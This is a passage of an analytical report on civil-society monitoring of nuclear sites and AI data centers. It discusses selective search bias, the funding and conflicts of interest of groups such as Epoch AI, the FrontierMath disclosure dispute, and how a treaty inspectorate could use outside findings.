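Officials sometimes pass tips to think tanks, because a public report lets them raise a concern without revealing how they learned of it. They often know whom to call. In *The Self-Appointed Spies Who Use Google Earth to Sniff Out Nukes*, Zegart writes that the civilian analysts include former senior officials with informal links to weapons inspectors, American policy makers and intelligence leaders. A tip can be accurate and save months of searching. But the official decides which sites to mention, and a reader may think the analysts found the site on their own. Analysts should say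 when an official pointed them to a site, even if they can't say who.

Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian argue more broadly that because money, skills and media attention are concentrated in the United States and Western Europe, analysts mostly examine countries that American leaders and their allies already worry about. They call this a "selective gaze", a term from the scholars Rothe and Shim. They say it accompanies a "clandestineness" narrative, in which anything hidden is suspicious and openness is proof of innocence. Each round of reports and calls for investigation then reinforces the suspicion.

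The three think this can make rival states more afraid of one another and deepen existing inequalities. Countries with little influence may see demands for transparency as one-sided and trust the system less. They also think the field has drifted from Rotblat's purpose, which was for citizens to hold their own governments to account. They warn that without that purpose, civilian monitoring may spread distrust. They wrote as organizers and did not claim that the workshop's participants agreed.

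Accurate findings can still mislead if analysts search some countries more thoroughly than others. Suppose two countries each hide ten data centers. Analysts search half of the first country and a twentieth of the second, and recognize 80 percent of the hidden sites in the areas they search. On average, they will find four sites in the first country and 0.4 in the second. The first country will appear to cheat ten times as much as the second, even though every accusation is true.

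Secrecy is also weaker evidence of a violation than it seems. Suppose 2 percent of suspicious military sites are secret nuclear plants, and 90 percent of those plants and 60 percent of the other sites have covers that block the view from above. Finding a cover would then raise the chance that a site is a plant only from 2 to 3 percent. AI companies routinely hide things from competitors, so a hidden data center would be even weaker evidence of a treaty violation.

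Laws have also sometimes limited the imagery available to analysts. For more than 20 years, American rules kept companies from selling images of Israel sharper than about 2 meters. Images at that resolution are too coarse for much of the detailed work analysts do on Iranian sites.

### What the analysts' defenders can point to

Civilian analysts have often contradicted Western officials or cleared countries that Washington distrusted of suspicion, as in the Maritan and Hasakah cases. The reporting on American losses and the school strike in 2026 embarrassed the analysts' own side. The *Nuclear Weapons Databook* covered American weapons first, and Kristensen still counts them.

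Korda writes that diplomats, frustrated by how much their own governments classify, have also used these outside counts to talk with other countries without revealing secrets. He adds that the work has opened debate in places such as China, where official information is scarce. Korda is describing his own team's influence, but his claim about diplomats is easy to believe because officials on both sides can cite a published number.

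These are good answers to the charge that analysts simply repeat what governments tell them, but not to the charge that they search unevenly. A group can correct the US government about Iran and still never look at a comparable site in France or India.

AI monitors have a better record on data centers than on chip smuggling. Epoch AI started its data center work with American sites, while nearly all the research on chip smuggling is about China.

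### Who pays the AI monitors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplies most of Epoch AI's donations. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The gifts with stated amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to about $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million, or 96 percent. The total leaves out small donations and the fees Epoch AI earns. The latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is larger than MacArthur's average yearly giving to the whole nuclear field, although it may have to last several years.

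Coefficient Giving also gave $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public data center tracker. Epoch AI announced on September 16 that it was expanding this research. Much of what the public knows about where AI chips are located therefore depends on one donor's continued funding.

Other groups have different mixtures of money:

| Group | Main sources of money | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
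| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, plus paid work for AI companies, investors and governments | It measures its own clients' data centers |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Coefficient Giving, which started it with $55 million in 2019, and other foundations | It shares a major funder with Epoch AI |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Foundations, governments, defense contractors and technology companies | Some donors gain or lose from the policies it studies |
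| Federation of American Scientists | Foundations, including the Future of Life Institute for work on AI and global risk | The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI |
| SemiAnalysis | Subscriptions and consulting for investors and technology companies | Clients pay to know things before the public does |

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a more traditional backer, supports the Federation of American Scientists' nuclear training course, according to the federation's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*.

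Coefficient Giving has also funded CNAS. If Epoch AI, CSET and CNAS all reached the same conclusion, they might well be right, but a skeptical Chinese official could point out that they share a donor. That donor could also weaken all three at once by changing its priorities, as MacArthur did to its grantees.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI has already had one serious dispute over company funding. In 2024 it developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

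In January 2025, after public criticism, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted that the group should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch AI was withholding a separate set for its own tests.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch AI changed a result. In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own test of the publicly released version of o3, which scored only about 10 percent. The model version and test conditions differed from those behind the earlier, higher figure, so the test did not disprove it, but publishing the lower score did not favor OpenAI, Epoch AI's client. The real failure was that readers and contributors didn't know about the funding and so could not take it into account.

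Epoch AI now lists its clients publicly, apart from some engagements worth less than $30,000. It says that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and that some government work stays confidential. The list gives no amounts for paid work, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's fees were a small or large part of its budget.

### When the monitored party is also a customer

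North Korea never hired the people who estimated its plutonium stocks, but Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its database covers data centers used by all three. Financial auditors are similarly paid by the companies they examine. AI monitors so far lack the professional standards and regulators that help limit this conflict of interest in auditing.

Some donors have also invested in the AI industry. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic in 2021, although Moskovitz has since moved his stake into a nonprofit. Epoch AI lists $600,000 from Tallinn and a grant from Schmidt's foundation, and Moskovitz's fortune funds Coefficient Giving. Another donor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, runs a fund that invests in AI. Epoch AI itself holds AI and chip stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

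It is hard to say what donors with such interests would want from monitors. An Anthropic shareholder might like to see a rival accused of breaking a limit, but might also want monitors to watch all companies less closely. There is no public evidence that any of these donors has tried to influence a data center estimate. Still, a government or company accused of violating a treaty could cite the investments and ask why it should accept the finding.

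Another conflict arises because investors will pay to hear early about events that can move share prices, such as a six-month delay at a large data center. A firm like SemiAnalysis has good reason to be accurate, because clients who lose money will leave, but it has much less reason to give a treaty body its best evidence for free or to let other researchers inspect its model.

Companies that own large data centers can also have ties to suppliers of satellite images. Google has been a shareholder in Planet since 2017, when it sold its satellite business to Planet. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 and has launched many of the satellites that photograph sites like it. Neither company is known to have used these connections to hide a data center. An agreement that relied on commercial images should still prevent owners of large data centers from influencing what suppliers release, because the existing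 rules on shutter control concern governments rather than companies.

### Mixed funding, open data and more countries

A group that depends on one donor could protect itself by finding several. If none provided more than a quarter of its budget, the group could lose any one of them and survive. But many small grants with conditions attached can make research harder. Toma argues that large, flexible commitments over several years allow groups to take risks and attract talent. Taking money from companies and governments also creates new conflicts of interest, so ten donors from one industry may be worse than a single foundation with no stake in that industry.

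Publishing data and methods helps more directly, because a Chinese engineer who distrusts Epoch AI's donors can still count the cooling fans in its satellite images. It does little to correct for groups searching some countries more than others, unless they also publish where they searched and found nothing. Readers can better interpret a list of 50 suspicious sites in one country if they know whether anyone searched the country next to it.

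More analysts outside the West would improve the choice of targets and increase others' trust in the results. The Federation of American Scientists' first training course, in 2025, took people from across the United States. Its second, in Montreal a year later, drew more than 250 applications and included participants from China, Indonesia, Kenya and Thailand, Korda writes. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian suggest a regional conference in Latin America, where Brazil already gives away images from its Earth-observation satellites and has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. But a few courses won't change who has the money, and analysts in an authoritarian country may be free to examine other governments but not their own.

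Civil-society monitors would also need satellite images that no single government can withhold. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to build a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups and is looking for a legal base outside American control. It still has to raise the money and work out how to keep its images from people who would misuse them. Until then, buying from suppliers in several countries is the most practical protection, since the United States, the European Union and China are unlikely to restrict the same images at the same time.

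### A formal channel to a treaty body

The IAEA has a routine way to use outsiders' work without relying on it. Krawec describes an internal database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear process, and ranks items by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand, usually spending five minutes to an hour a day. They compare what remains with the country's declarations and inspection results.

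Each IAEA analyst is assigned a set of countries and uses the material in yearly reviews of their nuclear programs. This partly offsets the uneven attention countries receive, because someone has to read about those that are not in the news. But the database will still contain far more about Iran than about a country that no think tank studies. Member states also question the neutrality of open sources, and the agency sometimes objects when outside analysts intervene in its work.

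The public database that Krawec proposes for AI would make evidence easier to find, but the researchers who built it would not have the confidential declarations and inspection reports that an AI inspectorate could compare it with. The inspectorate could accept submissions from anyone who disclosed their funders, clients, shareholdings and image suppliers, and whether an official had tipped them off. It could also publish how many submissions it had received about each country and how many it had followed up, so that uneven attention would at least be visible.

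A formal role might bring outside groups steadier public funding, but it might also make them more cautious. For that reason, some people in the nuclear field want it to stay as varied and loosely organized as it is now. If the agreement's members paid into a common fund, no single donor could end the work. But the United States and China would probably supply most of the money, and they would also have the most to lose from the analysts' findings.
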